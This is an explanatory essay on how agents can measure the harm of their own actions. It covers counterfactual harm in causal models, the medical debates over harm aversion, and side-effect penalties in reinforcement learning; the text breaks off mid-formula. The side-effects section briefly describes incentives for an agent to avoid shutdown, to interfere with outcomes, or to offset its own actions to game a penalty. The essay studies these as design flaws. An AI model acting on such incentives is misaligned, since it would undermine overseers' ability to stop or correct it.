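# How agents should reason about the harm of their own actions in sequential decision problems

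## Sequential decisions and counterfactual comparison

In a sequential decision problem, an agent chooses repeatedly, and each choice affects the situation in which it next chooses. Examples include treating a patient over several days and managing someone's savings. The agent may be a person or a computer program. It can harm someone through one bad step or through several steps that would each have been harmless alone, and the harm may come long after the act. To say how much harm the agent did, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and there is more than one way to make that comparison over many steps.

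Suppose a patient comes into intensive care with signs of an infection, and the doctor decides to wait. By the next morning the patient is worse. The doctor starts antibiotics, but a day later the patient is no better. Did waiting do harm? *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) starts from nearly the same question, whether the patient would have recovered if the antibiotics had come a day earlier. The chart alone isn't enough to settle this, because perhaps no antibiotic would have worked on this infection. The doctor would have to know how this particular patient would have fared on an earlier dose, which also depends on what the doctor would have done on the second day after a better first night.

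### Markov decision processes

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For the doctor, the state is the patient's condition at a given moment, as measured by vital signs and laboratory results, and the actions are the available treatments. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the patient will next be in state s′ if the doctor takes action a in state s. The reward R(s, a) scores taking action a in state s, with higher numbers being better.

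The Markov assumption is that, given the present state and action, nothing earlier in the history helps to predict what comes next. The state must therefore include anything from the past that would help with that prediction. If a patient's reaction to a drug depends on a dose from three days ago, for example, the state has to include a record of that dose.

A policy is a rule that assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each action. An agent that follows a policy leaves behind a path of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, with a reward r at each step. The return of the path is the discounted sum

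r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In reinforcement learning, a program uses experience to find a policy with as high an expected return as possible, that is, the highest average over all the paths that might come about.

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025) applies this model to hospital patients with sudden breathlessness. The state is the patient's health on a given day, and the only choice is whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed water. The final reward is +100 if the patient goes home alive and −100 if the patient dies, and all earlier rewards are zero. The discount factor is 0.99, so a death eight days ahead counts about 92 per cent as much as a death today. With the same factor, a loss a hundred steps ahead would count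 about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, so an agent has less reason to avoid damage the later it comes.

Actions with a high expected return can also do a good deal of harm to individuals. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) illustrates this with four imaginary patients who each face a choice between surgery and medication at two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the best total outcome for the group, 30, so an agent that maximises expected return will choose it, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Surgery followed by medication lowers the total to 29 and cuts that share to a quarter.

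Li and colleagues can count the harmed patients because they specified in advance how each patient would do under either treatment. In a real hospital, each patient gets one treatment at a time, so no one can observe the outcome under the other.

### Structural causal models

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that a Markov decision process is enough for forecasting and designing policies, but not for working out where a different action would have led on a particular occasion. In a medical case, its transition probabilities describe what tends to happen to patients in a given state, but leave out whatever was peculiar to a particular patient on a particular night.

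A structural causal model puts it in. In such a model each variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and of a noise term, which stands for everything else that bears on it. A Markov decision process in this form has the equation

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ)

where S is the state, A the action and U the noise. All the chance now sits in U: the strain of the bacterium, say, or the strength of the patient's immune response. Once the noise values and the actions are settled, only one path can follow.

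When the noise is a separate item, one can evaluate counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) gives a three-step procedure. In the first step, abduction, one infers the noise from what one observed. In the second, action, one replaces the agent's choice with the alternative and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the third, prediction, one recomputes the outcome using the altered choice and the inferred noise.

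An invented model of the patient shows how this goes. Let severity run upward from 0, let an antibiotic take off 2 points a day, and let the noise average zero:

severity tomorrow = severity today − 2 × antibiotic + noise

The patient arrives at 5. The doctor waits, and severity rises to 8. The doctor then gives the antibiotic, and severity stays at 8.

- **Abduction.** The first day's noise was 8 − 5 = 3. The second day's was 8 − (8 − 2) = 2.
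- **Action.** Set the first day's antibiotic to 1 and keep the second day's at 1.
- **Prediction.** Severity after the first day would have been 5 − 2 + 3 = 6, and after the second 6 − 2 + 2 = 6.

So with antibiotics on both days, the patient would have ended at 6 instead of 8. The same procedure gives the results for the other possible courses of treatment. The last column shows the forecast the doctor would have made on arrival, with the noise set to its average of zero.

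| Antibiotics | Severity after day 1 | Severity after day 2 | Forecast on arrival for day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither day | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Second day only (what happened) | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| First day only | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Both days | 6 | 6 | 1 |

### Why a forecast is not a counterfactual

The forecast for treatment on both days was 1, and the patient ended at 8. Of that 7-point gap, 5 points were bad luck that would have struck under any treatment, so blaming the delay for the whole gap would greatly overstate its effect. The forecast predicts the result of an intervention, treating on both days, using only the evidence available beforehand, while the counterfactual also uses evidence that came to light later.

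Pearl, Glymour and Jewell make the point with a driver who takes a surface street instead of the freeway, sits in traffic for an hour and thinks "I should have taken the freeway". The hour-long drive suggests that traffic was unusually heavy that day, perhaps because of a brush fire, so it is also evidence about how long the freeway would have taken. No experiment can measure that time directly, because nobody can drive both roads at once. Sending another driver, or taking the freeway the next day, gives an approximation that is better the more similar the circumstances are.

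In the antibiotic model, an agent could still rely on forecasts if it compared two of them (3 against 1) and never compared a forecast with an outcome, but only because the drug lowers every patient's severity by 2 points. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) gives a case where comparing forecasts fails completely. A player guesses how a fair coin will land and wins a dollar if the guess is right. Before the toss, "heads" and "tails" each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, so the difference between the forecasts is zero. But a player who has just won knows how the coin landed, and can be certain that the other guess would have lost. Pearl uses the example to criticise an easy mistake in reinforcement learning, which is to infer that because an action tends to bring a reward, it would have brought the reward this time.

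The evidence often narrows down the noise without determining it, so the answer is a probability. In another of Pearl's examples, two independent fair coins decide whether a room contains oxygen and whether someone strikes a match, and a fire needs both. If someone is made to strike a match, a fire starts half the time. If all we know about a room is that it has no fire, three of the four equally likely combinations remain, and only one of them includes oxygen, so the chance that a match would have led to a fire is one in three. If the match coin always lands the same way as the oxygen coin, that chance drops to zero, because a room without fire must then be a room without oxygen. Yet an experimenter who strikes matches at random would still see them start a fire half the time.

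Counterfactual comparison faces a serious obstacle in sequential problems. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) stress that many structural causal models fit the same Markov decision process and can give different counterfactuals. Even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities may therefore not be enough to determine whether a different dose would have saved a patient.

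Keeping the noise fixed is useful for training agents as well as for doctors reviewing past decisions. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that imagines a new future for each alternative action mixes the effect of the action with luck. Its agents instead take a recorded path and predict how it would have changed under a different action with the same luck. Where the effects of actions were easier to predict than the surroundings, the agents learned to produce these edited paths more easily than new futures, and they learned better policies.

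### Harm as a comparison

Most of the technical work relies on a theory of harm from philosophy called the counterfactual comparative account: an act harms a person if that person would have been better off had the agent not done it. Hanna (2016), in *Harm*, explains "would have been" in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone. The comparison is with how well off the person is in the closest world where the event does not occur. Closeness serves roughly the same purpose as the fixed noise in a causal model, since it keeps the alternative from differing in ways unrelated to the act.

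On this account, getting worse is different from being harmed. In the table, the patient goes from 5 to 6 even on the best treatment available, so it would be odd to say that a doctor who gave that treatment harmed the patient. By the same reasoning, a patient who recovers may still have been harmed if they would have recovered sooner without the doctor's intervention.

In *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg (2025) call the counterfactual comparative account the most popular account of harm at present and set out the best-known objection to it. Knight, who has learned to manage his anger, chokes Phil. Without the training, he would have dismembered him. Choking surely harms Phil, but the account implies that it doesn't, because Phil would have been worse off given what Knight would have done instead. One rival view compares how Phil fares with how he would have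 fared had Knight done nothing to him at all. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turn the philosophical account into a formula and let the modeller choose a default action for comparison, such as giving a placebo.

### What many steps leave open

Richens and colleagues work mainly with agents that act once. If an agent treats a patient over even two days, "had the agent not done it" no longer refers to a single alternative.

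Whether the doctor left the patient better or worse off depends on what we compare the doctor's conduct with. The patient ended up 2 points worse off than with antibiotics on both days, but 2 points better off than with no antibiotics.

The total harm also depends on how it is added up over time. Compared with treatment on both days, the patient was 2 points worse after the first day and still 2 points worse after the second. The total is 4 if each day's suffering counts and 2 if only the final condition does. Li and colleagues assess harm at every step and add it up with a discount, which gives later harm less weight.

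The harm of waiting also depends on what the doctor would have done later. The calculation above assumed that the doctor would have treated on the second day whatever happened on the first. Suppose instead that the doctor gives antibiotics only at a severity of 7 or more, which is consistent with everything the doctor did. After an early dose, the patient would have been at 6 on the second morning and the doctor would have given no antibiotics that day. The patient would still have ended at 8, so waiting did no harm as measured by the final severity reading.

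It is harder to decide which chance events to hold fixed. The recomputed path kept the second day's bad luck of 2 points. If that bad luck was an infection caught on the ward, and a patient at 6 would have moved to a different ward, it is not obvious that the infection belongs in the comparison. A causal model avoids the issue only because the modeller has written the noise as a term that actions cannot affect. Some philosophers doubt that anything in the world corresponds to such a term. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes are chancy, the standard approach to counterfactuals makes the value of any event for a person wildly indeterminate, from terrible harm to great benefit. They think the counterfactual account can avoid this result only with a theory of counterfactuals that ignores freak scenarios. Wingårdh (2026),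 in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, goes further, arguing that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off. If so, the numbers in the table are definite only because of how the model was written.

The final question is which step or agent to hold responsible for the harm. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) handles problems with several agents by changing one agent's action at one step and replaying the path with the same noise. Suppose a second doctor takes over on the second day and follows the rule of treating at 7 or above. If the first doctor had treated the patient, the second would not have, and the patient would have ended at 8. If the second doctor had not treated the patient, the patient would have ended at 10. Changing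 only one action cannot get the patient to 6, although the two doctors could have done so together.

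## The harm of a single decision

When an agent acts only once, it has nothing to add up over time and no later choices to consider. Applying the formula of Richens and colleagues to this case requires a causal model of the situation, a measure of how well off the affected person is, and a default action.

### The formula

Let a be the action, y the outcome and x the context, meaning everything relevant that the action cannot affect, such as a patient's medical history. U(a, x, y) is the utility of the person affected. The agent may be pursuing something else entirely and may know nothing about this person's preferences. The default action is ā. Once the outcome is known, the harm of the action is

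h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have led to. The probability that the default would have led to y*, given what happened, comes from abduction, action and prediction. For each y*, one takes the amount by which the person would have been better off, or zero if they would have been no better off, and then averages. The benefit b(a, x, y) is the same sum with the two utilities swapped.

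An agent can judge an action in advance by its expected harm, E[h | a, x], the average of h over the outcomes the action might lead to.

Harm and benefit together account for everything the action changes. For any number d, max{0, d} − max{0, −d} = d. If d is the actual utility minus the counterfactual one, averaging both sides gives the first theorem of Richens and colleagues:

E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]

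In other words, an action's gain over the default is its expected benefit minus its expected harm. If one action has more expected harm than another and more expected benefit by the same amount, the two have equal expected utility, and an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to choose between them. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty and call the result the harm-penalised utility:

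V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λh(a, x, y)

An agent with harm aversion λ that maximises the expected value of V will accept one more unit of expected harm only for at least 1 + λ more units of expected benefit. With λ = 0 it maximises ordinary expected utility, and with λ = 2 it requires at least three units of expected benefit per unit of expected harm.

The default action always has zero harm because it is compared with itself. That doesn't make it a good action, and choosing a different default can give a very different measure of harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern have proposed a rival definition, which starts from what actually caused the bad outcome.

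### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues motivate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Survival is 80 per cent either way (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 for treatment 1). According to Richens and colleagues, doctors still systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

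In the causal model, each patient has three independent traits. Half of the patients are robust enough to survive the disease untreated, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. These percentages determine the proportion of patients with each combination of traits.

| Share of patients who | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| survive with or without it | 0.5 | 0.4 |
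| survive only with it | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| survive only without it | 0 | 0.1 |
| die with or without it | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. The expected harm is the share of patients who would survive without the treatment but die with it, which is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4, so the net gain is 0.3 for both, consistent with their equal survival rates. The expected harm-penalised utility is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2, so treatment 1 is better for any positive λ.

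The formula also applies after a death. Of the 20 per cent who die on treatment 2, half were robust and would have lived without it, so the harm to a patient who has died on it is 0.5. The harm to a patient who has died on treatment 1 is zero. Recording the cause of death would not fully replace this calculation, because every death on treatment 2 is due to the allergy, but half of those patients would have died of the disease anyway.

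### Harm aversion and risk aversion

Richens and colleagues use an example to distinguish harm aversion from risk aversion. An investor, Alice, has put $80 into the stock market. Her return is normally distributed, with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor K up to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and refund her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

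An assistant that maximises the expected return picks K = 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant maximises the expected return minus λ times its variance, the standard approach in portfolio theory. It never makes the clever trade, whatever the value of λ. It multiplies the investment when λ is low and cancels the investment once λ exceeds about 0.003. The trade does not change the variance, but the assistant counts the variance against the trade even though the market would have produced it anyway.

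The harm-averse assistant compares the result of each action with what Alice's original investment would have earned in the same market. The clever trade makes her $10 better off in every case, so its harm is zero. Cancelling has an expected harm of about $51, since more often than not she would have earned more than $80. Multiplying the investment does harm only when the market return is negative, because it then increases her loss.

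But harm aversion makes an agent cautious only when λ is fairly high. Each extra multiple of the investment adds $100 to the expected return and only about $8 to the expected harm. The harm-averse assistant therefore picks K = 20 until λ reaches about 12, then switches to the clever trade.

Richens and colleagues also applied the method to a real drug, aripiprazole, using a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to randomised trials. In the model, as the dose rises, the average improvement in symptoms increases and then levels off, while individual responses vary more. The harm of a dose is the worsening it causes compared with no drug. The average effect is greatest at 19.3 milligrams a day, but with λ = 100 the best dose drops to 17.3. Near the top of the curve, lowering the dose can cut the expected harm by 90 per cent while losing only 2 per cent of the effect.

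There was very little harm to cut. With the researchers' listed parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 milligrams works out at about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. This is why it takes a λ of 100 to move the dose by 2 milligrams. The figures also depend on how the model relates a patient's responses at different doses, which a trial that gives each patient a single dose cannot test.

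### Why scoring outcomes is not enough

An agent might be able to avoid harm without using counterfactuals. In the two-treatment case, one could give a death on treatment 2 a lower score than a death on treatment 1. An agent that maximised this score would choose treatment 1, and nobody would have to ask what would have happened otherwise.

Richens and colleagues prove that no such score works in every environment. Their proof covers any objective that is the expected value of a function J(a, x, y) of the action, the context and the outcome, but not of what would have happened under another action. Expected utility, the discounted reward in reinforcement learning and scores learned from human feedback all have this form. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm.

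The theorem is that for any J, there is a change in the environment after which maximising J can lead to strictly harmful actions, even if the agent retrains. It requires a default action and two others whose possible utilities overlap, meaning that the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of any other. Unlike maximising J, maximising the harm-penalised utility with a positive λ never leads to a strictly harmful action, because any action with at least as much expected utility and less expected harm than the one chosen would have a higher expected V.

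The proof relies on the fact that models can agree on all the outcome statistics and disagree about harm. Take treatment 2, with 50 per cent survival untreated and 80 per cent treated. Move a share δ of the patients between the rows of the table like this:

| Share of patients who | |
|---|---|
| survive with or without it | 0.4 − δ |
| survive only with it | 0.4 + δ |
| survive only without it | 0.1 + δ |
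| die with or without it | 0.1 − δ |

The survival rate is 80 per cent with the treatment and 50 per cent without it, whatever the value of δ, but the expected harm, 0.1 + δ, changes with δ. Setting δ = −0.1 gives the column for treatment 1.

In a hypothetical second world, the two treatments swap columns, so that treatment 1 kills a tenth of patients who would have lived and treatment 2 kills none. To avoid needless harm, an agent must choose treatment 1 in the first world and treatment 2 in the second. But survival is 80 per cent with both treatments in both worlds, so each treatment has the same expected value of J in the two worlds. If J ranks one treatment higher, it therefore favours the harmful choice in one of the worlds. If the treatments tie, J does not rule out the harmful choice in either world.

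The general proof applies the same method to any three actions that satisfy the condition. It sets their outcome probabilities so that their expected utilities are equal, then raises or lowers the harm of one action without changing any outcome statistics. If the other two actions are not already suitably matched in harm, it mixes one of them with the harmless default until they are.

The theorem guarantees that a bad environment exists for each objective, not that an agent is likely to meet one. A score that penalises deaths on treatment 2 could work well for decades if the pharmacology stays the same. Even the harm-averse agent could not learn from outcome data which of the two worlds it was in, because both produce identical data. It chooses correctly only if someone gives it the right causal model.

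### What a trial can establish about harm

Suppose all we have is a randomised trial in which 50 per cent of untreated patients and 80 per cent of treated patients survived. None of the shares in the table can be negative, so δ must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The expected harm is therefore somewhere between 0 and 0.2. This holds for both treatments, since their trial results are the same. In general, with Y₁ and Y₀ for the outcomes with and without treatment, and 1 for survival,

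max{0, P(Y₀ = 1) − P(Y₁ = 1)} ≤ expected harm ≤ min{P(Y₀ = 1), P(Y₁ = 0)}

The lower bound is how far the treatment reduces survival on average, or zero if it doesn't. A harmed patient is one who would survive without the treatment and die with it, so the upper bound is the smaller of the share who would survive without it and the share who would die with it. A bigger trial gives more precise estimates of the two survival rates but does not narrow the range between the bounds. To tell the treatments apart, a doctor would need other knowledge, such as how the drugs work or who is allergic.

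### Whether unobservable outcomes should guide decisions

Dawid and Senn (2023) conclude in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that such quantities have no place in decisions about treatment, and call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". They would instead give a patient whichever treatment has the higher recovery rate among patients with the same known characteristics. They doubt that the outcome of a treatment nobody gave really exists unless the universe is fully deterministic. Even then, they add, a doctor could act only on the limited information available.

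Their ethical objection is easier to test. Their rule produces the most recoveries possible for any rule using the same information, so wherever a harm-averse rule leads to a different choice, fewer patients recover. In their example, taken from Mueller and Pearl, a drug raises the recovery rate from 21 to 49 per cent. The data in this example are enough to calculate exactly that 49 per cent of patients recover only with the drug and 21 per cent only without it. If harm counts three times as much as benefit (λ = 2), the doctor should withhold the drug, because 3 × 0.21 is more than 0.49. As a result, 28 fewer patients in every hundred recover.

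Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, make the same point about policy, arguing that if the outcome is death and policymakers maximise a counterfactual utility, then in general "more people will die". They add that patients will almost never find out whether a treatment harmed them in this sense, so nobody can directly observe whether a harm-averse policy worked as intended. Where the data give only a range for harm, the analyst needs a further rule for choosing within it, such as minimising the worst-case regret, and different rules can lead to different treatments.

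The loss of lives is a strong argument against a high λ when survival is all that matters and the doctor cannot tell patients apart. The argument doesn't apply to choosing treatment 1 over treatment 2, which loses no lives on average. Even a very small λ would lead to that choice, but it is difficult to make because the trial results don't show which treatment is which.

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, defend the counterfactual approach from the patient's point of view. In their example, 10 per cent of treated patients and 10 per cent of untreated patients die in a drug trial. This could mean that the drug has no effect on anyone's survival, or that it saves 10 per cent of patients and kills another 10 per cent. Suppose the drug also relieves pain for a while. If it has no effect on survival, everyone would be glad to take it. If it saves some patients and kills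 others, they argue, people with mild pain would avoid it, while some of those in unbearable pain would take the risk.

The people with mild pain may not be right to refuse the drug. If they know nothing more about themselves, their chance of dying is 10 per cent with or without it. To refuse it, they would have to regard death from a drug they chose to take as worse than death from the disease. The two sides disagree mainly about whether it is worse, and no data could settle that question.

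Mueller and Pearl have a more practical argument too. If a drug kills some people and saves others, it is worth looking for a way to tell them apart. In their numerical example, about half of the men and half of the women who receive the drug in a trial survive, against 21 per cent of those who don't. The researchers then add a survey of patients who were free to choose, of whom 70 per cent took the drug:

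| Survival rate | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, with drug | 49% | 49% |
| Trial, without drug | 21% | 21% |
| Survey, chose the drug | 27% | 70% |
| Survey, avoided the drug | 70% | 70% |

When men chose for themselves, 70 per cent survived, but only 49 per cent would survive if all of them took the drug. The drug must therefore kill at least 21 per cent of men, all of whom would have avoided it and lived if left to choose. It cannot kill more, because only 21 per cent of men survive without it. So the harm to men is exactly 0.21. The same kind of calculation gives a harm of zero for women, although the trial alone shows almost no difference between the sexes.

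Critics of the approach reach the same finding without counterfactuals. In a reply to Mueller and Pearl, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) divide the men by whether they would have chosen the drug. Taking it lowers survival from 70 per cent to zero among those who would have avoided it, and raises survival from zero to 70 per cent among those who would have chosen it. These are ordinary average effects that can be calculated by combining the trial and the survey. Dawid and Senn conclude that the doctor should ask each man what he wants and do it. This would give a recovery rate of 70 per cent, better than treating everyone or no one.

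Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this agreement holds whenever trial and survey data can be properly combined. The data are then enough to prove that a treatment does some counterfactual harm exactly when they are enough to prove that it lowers average survival in at least one of the two groups. Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that counterfactual reasoning is unnecessary for detecting harm.

This result covers only harm that the data can prove. In the two-treatment example, the lower bound on harm is zero for both treatments and both raise average survival, so neither kind of analysis detects harm from the trial data alone. Yet one patient in ten dies from Treatment 2 and would have lived without it. Combining the two kinds of data is also hard in practice, because the people in the trial and the survey have to be alike. Dawid and Senn cite an arthritis study called TARGET, whose two halves had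 nearly identical designs, but patients on the same drug fared differently in each half.

### Whether harm aversion is consistent

Another objection is that preferences about counterfactuals are irrational. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) describes an example by Gelman and Mikhaeil with two games of Russian roulette. The first kills the player with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7. The utility function gives 1 point for choosing the first game when only the first would have spared the player, and half a point for choosing the second when only the second would have. If the two outcomes are independent, the expected utility is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 for the first game and 1/2 × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42 for the second, so maximizing expected utility means choosing the game that is more likely to kill the player.

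Koch and colleagues reply that, in other cases with the same probabilities, it can be reasonable to give more weight to causing harm than to failing to prevent it. Suppose a judge must either release a defendant or demand cash bail, and 5/6 of defendants avoid a new arrest if released and 6/7 do under bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a new arrest in 14 per cent of cases and causes one in 12 per cent. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause a crime by coercion than to fail to prevent one could reasonably choose release. The roulette example therefore shows only that this weighting is absurd for roulette.

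Their main result is that maximising an expected counterfactual utility satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard consistency conditions for choice under risk, as long as the things being ranked include what would have happened under each alternative. If only actual outcomes are ranked, such preferences can violate the axioms, and they can even be cyclic when the comparison depends on which options are available. The harm-penalised utility avoids cycles if the default is fixed, since every action then gets a single number.

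However, consistency is a modest virtue, and the proof doesn't establish how large λ should be. Evidence also remains a problem. Koch and Imai had already shown that the expected value of a counterfactual utility can be computed from outcome statistics only if the utility is additive, meaning that the outcomes under different actions contribute separately. A penalty for patients who would die with treatment and live without it depends on both outcomes together, so its expected value can't be computed from those statistics alone.

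### Deciding with bounds

A doctor may not need to know the exact harm, though. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, rewrite the harm-averse rule for the choice between treating and not treating. The rule is to treat if the expected benefit is more than 1 + λ times the expected harm. Since benefit equals the average gain in recovery plus harm, the rule comes to this:

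treat if expected harm < average gain ÷ λ

We can learn the average gain from a trial, so an upper bound on the harm can be enough to show that a treatment passes. In the two-treatment example, the average gain is 0.3 and the harm is at most 0.2, so both treatments pass for any λ below 1.5. At λ = 2, the harm would have to be below 0.15. Both treatments meet that condition, but we can't tell this from the trial.

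Dawid and Senn give another example, with the same 49 and 21 per cent recovery rates but different survey data, to show that harm can remain uncertain even with both kinds of data. Here it lies between 0 and 0.12. Watson and Beckers point out that this uncertainty does not prevent a decision at λ = 2, the value Dawid and Senn use. The drug passes because even the maximum harm of 0.12 is below the threshold of 0.28 ÷ 2 = 0.14.

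In their own example, the upper bound is 0.16, just too high. They lower it to 0.115 by assuming that the drug does not reduce anyone's chance of recovery, whatever hidden condition the person has. This is weaker than assuming that the drug harms no one, because in their models chance still affects the outcome after all the causes are fixed, so a patient may recover without the drug by good luck and fail to recover with it by bad luck.

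When a model allows for luck, even a treatment that does nothing can have positive expected harm. If a patient has an even chance of recovery and an inert pill doesn't change that chance, the models of Watson and Beckers treat the outcomes with and without the pill as independent. The pill's expected harm is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and so is its expected benefit. A value of λ meant for deterministic models is therefore stricter than intended in these models. Watson and Beckers suggest using the harm of an ineffective treatment as a reference point when setting λ.

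## What the agent's course of action is compared with

For a single decision, the default is one action, but an agent that acts repeatedly needs a baseline for every step. There are four common ways to choose this baseline. Let s₀, s₁, … be the states that actually occur, and let bₜ be the baseline state at time t. Let N(s) be the state that would follow s if the agent did nothing for one step (the no-op), with chance events held fixed.

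The last two columns apply each baseline to the intensive-care patient from earlier, who arrived at a severity of 5, received antibiotics only on the second day and ended at 8.

| Baseline | bₜ | Patient's baseline severity | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | 5 | 3 |
| Initial inaction | N applied t times to s₀ | 10 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | N(sₜ₋₁) | 10 | 0 |
| Default policy (antibiotics on both days) | the state that policy would have reached by time t | 6 | 2 |

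The starting-state baseline attributes the whole course of the disease to the doctor. Under both inaction baselines, waiting on the first day counts as harmless because the doctor also waits in the baseline.

Most of what we know about these baselines comes from research on side effects in reinforcement learning. A typical case is a robot that earns a reward for carrying a box across a room and breaks a vase on the way, because nobody thought to mention the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

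r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; bₜ₊₁)

The term d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline state, and β is the weight of the penalty. If d measured harm to a person, this would be the harm penalty of Richens and colleagues, applied at every step. But side-effects researchers want a penalty that works before anyone has written down what people value, so they measure what the agent could still bring about, because they expect damage to usually reduce the agent's options.

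### Three measures of deviation

Unreachability, the simplest measure, depends on whether the agent can still get from its current state sₜ to the baseline state bₜ. It equals 1 − R(sₜ; bₜ), where R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version, R shrinks with the number of steps needed. Any irreversible act gets the maximum penalty, so once an agent has broken one vase, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking more.

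Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to all states:

d(sₜ; bₜ) = (1/|S|) × Σ max{0, R(bₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s)}

where the sum runs over every state s, and |S| is the number of states. Take a room with two vases, which has four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. From the first state the agent can reach all four. After breaking one vase it can reach two, so the penalty is 1/2. After breaking both it can reach only one, and the penalty is 3/4. Unreachability is 1 in both cases.

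*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) generalised this to attainable utility, which replaces the states with a set of arbitrary goals and penalises changes in how well the agent could achieve each of them. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being shut down keeps options it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalise this.

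Relative reachability has the same form as the harm formula, including the maximum with zero, but it uses the agent's options in place of a person's welfare. Some of the bad incentives in the results below come from the baseline, and some come from using options as a stand-in for welfare.

### Interference

The starting-state baseline has the practical advantage of requiring only a record of how things were, with no model of how they would have gone otherwise. It works well when only the agent changes the environment. Otherwise, the penalty also covers changes the agent didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands.

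Krakovna and colleagues use a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant to illustrate what they call interference. A dish of sushi moves one square along the belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward by walking to a goal square, which takes equally long whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt on the way. Once the customer has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains sushi. An agent penalized whenever states become unreachable therefore has a reason to knock the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it.

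### Offsetting

The initial inaction baseline removes that reason, since the customer would have eaten the sushi without the agent too. But it creates another problem, called offsetting. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent keeps being penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. Its best plan is to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward and put the vase back.

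*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) adds that undoing an old change can itself cause harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on the change. An agent that built a bridge ten years ago should not take it down just because the river had no bridge when the agent started.

A penalty on harm to people would not lead to offsetting in the vase case. Nobody is worse off because the vase is whole, so the harm is zero at every step and putting the vase back would not reduce the penalty. However, the initial inaction baseline has a different flaw as a standard of harm. Someone who pulls a man out of a river and then steals his wallet still leaves him much better off than if the rescuer had stayed at home, so the theft is harmless by that baseline.

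### Delayed effects

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. The agent receives one penalty for taking the vase off the belt, when it earns the reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is and adds no penalty. The stepwise baseline also counts the theft as harm, because the man would have kept his wallet if his rescuer had done nothing at that moment.

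In its plain form, though, it misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, a no-op on the latest step would not have saved it, so the baseline already includes the broken vase.

The usual repair is the inaction rollout. One takes the actual state and the baseline state, imagines the agent doing nothing from then on in each, and compares the two futures. In one, the vase falls and breaks. In the other, it stays in the agent's hands. Krakovna and colleagues score each future by a discounted average,

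(1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

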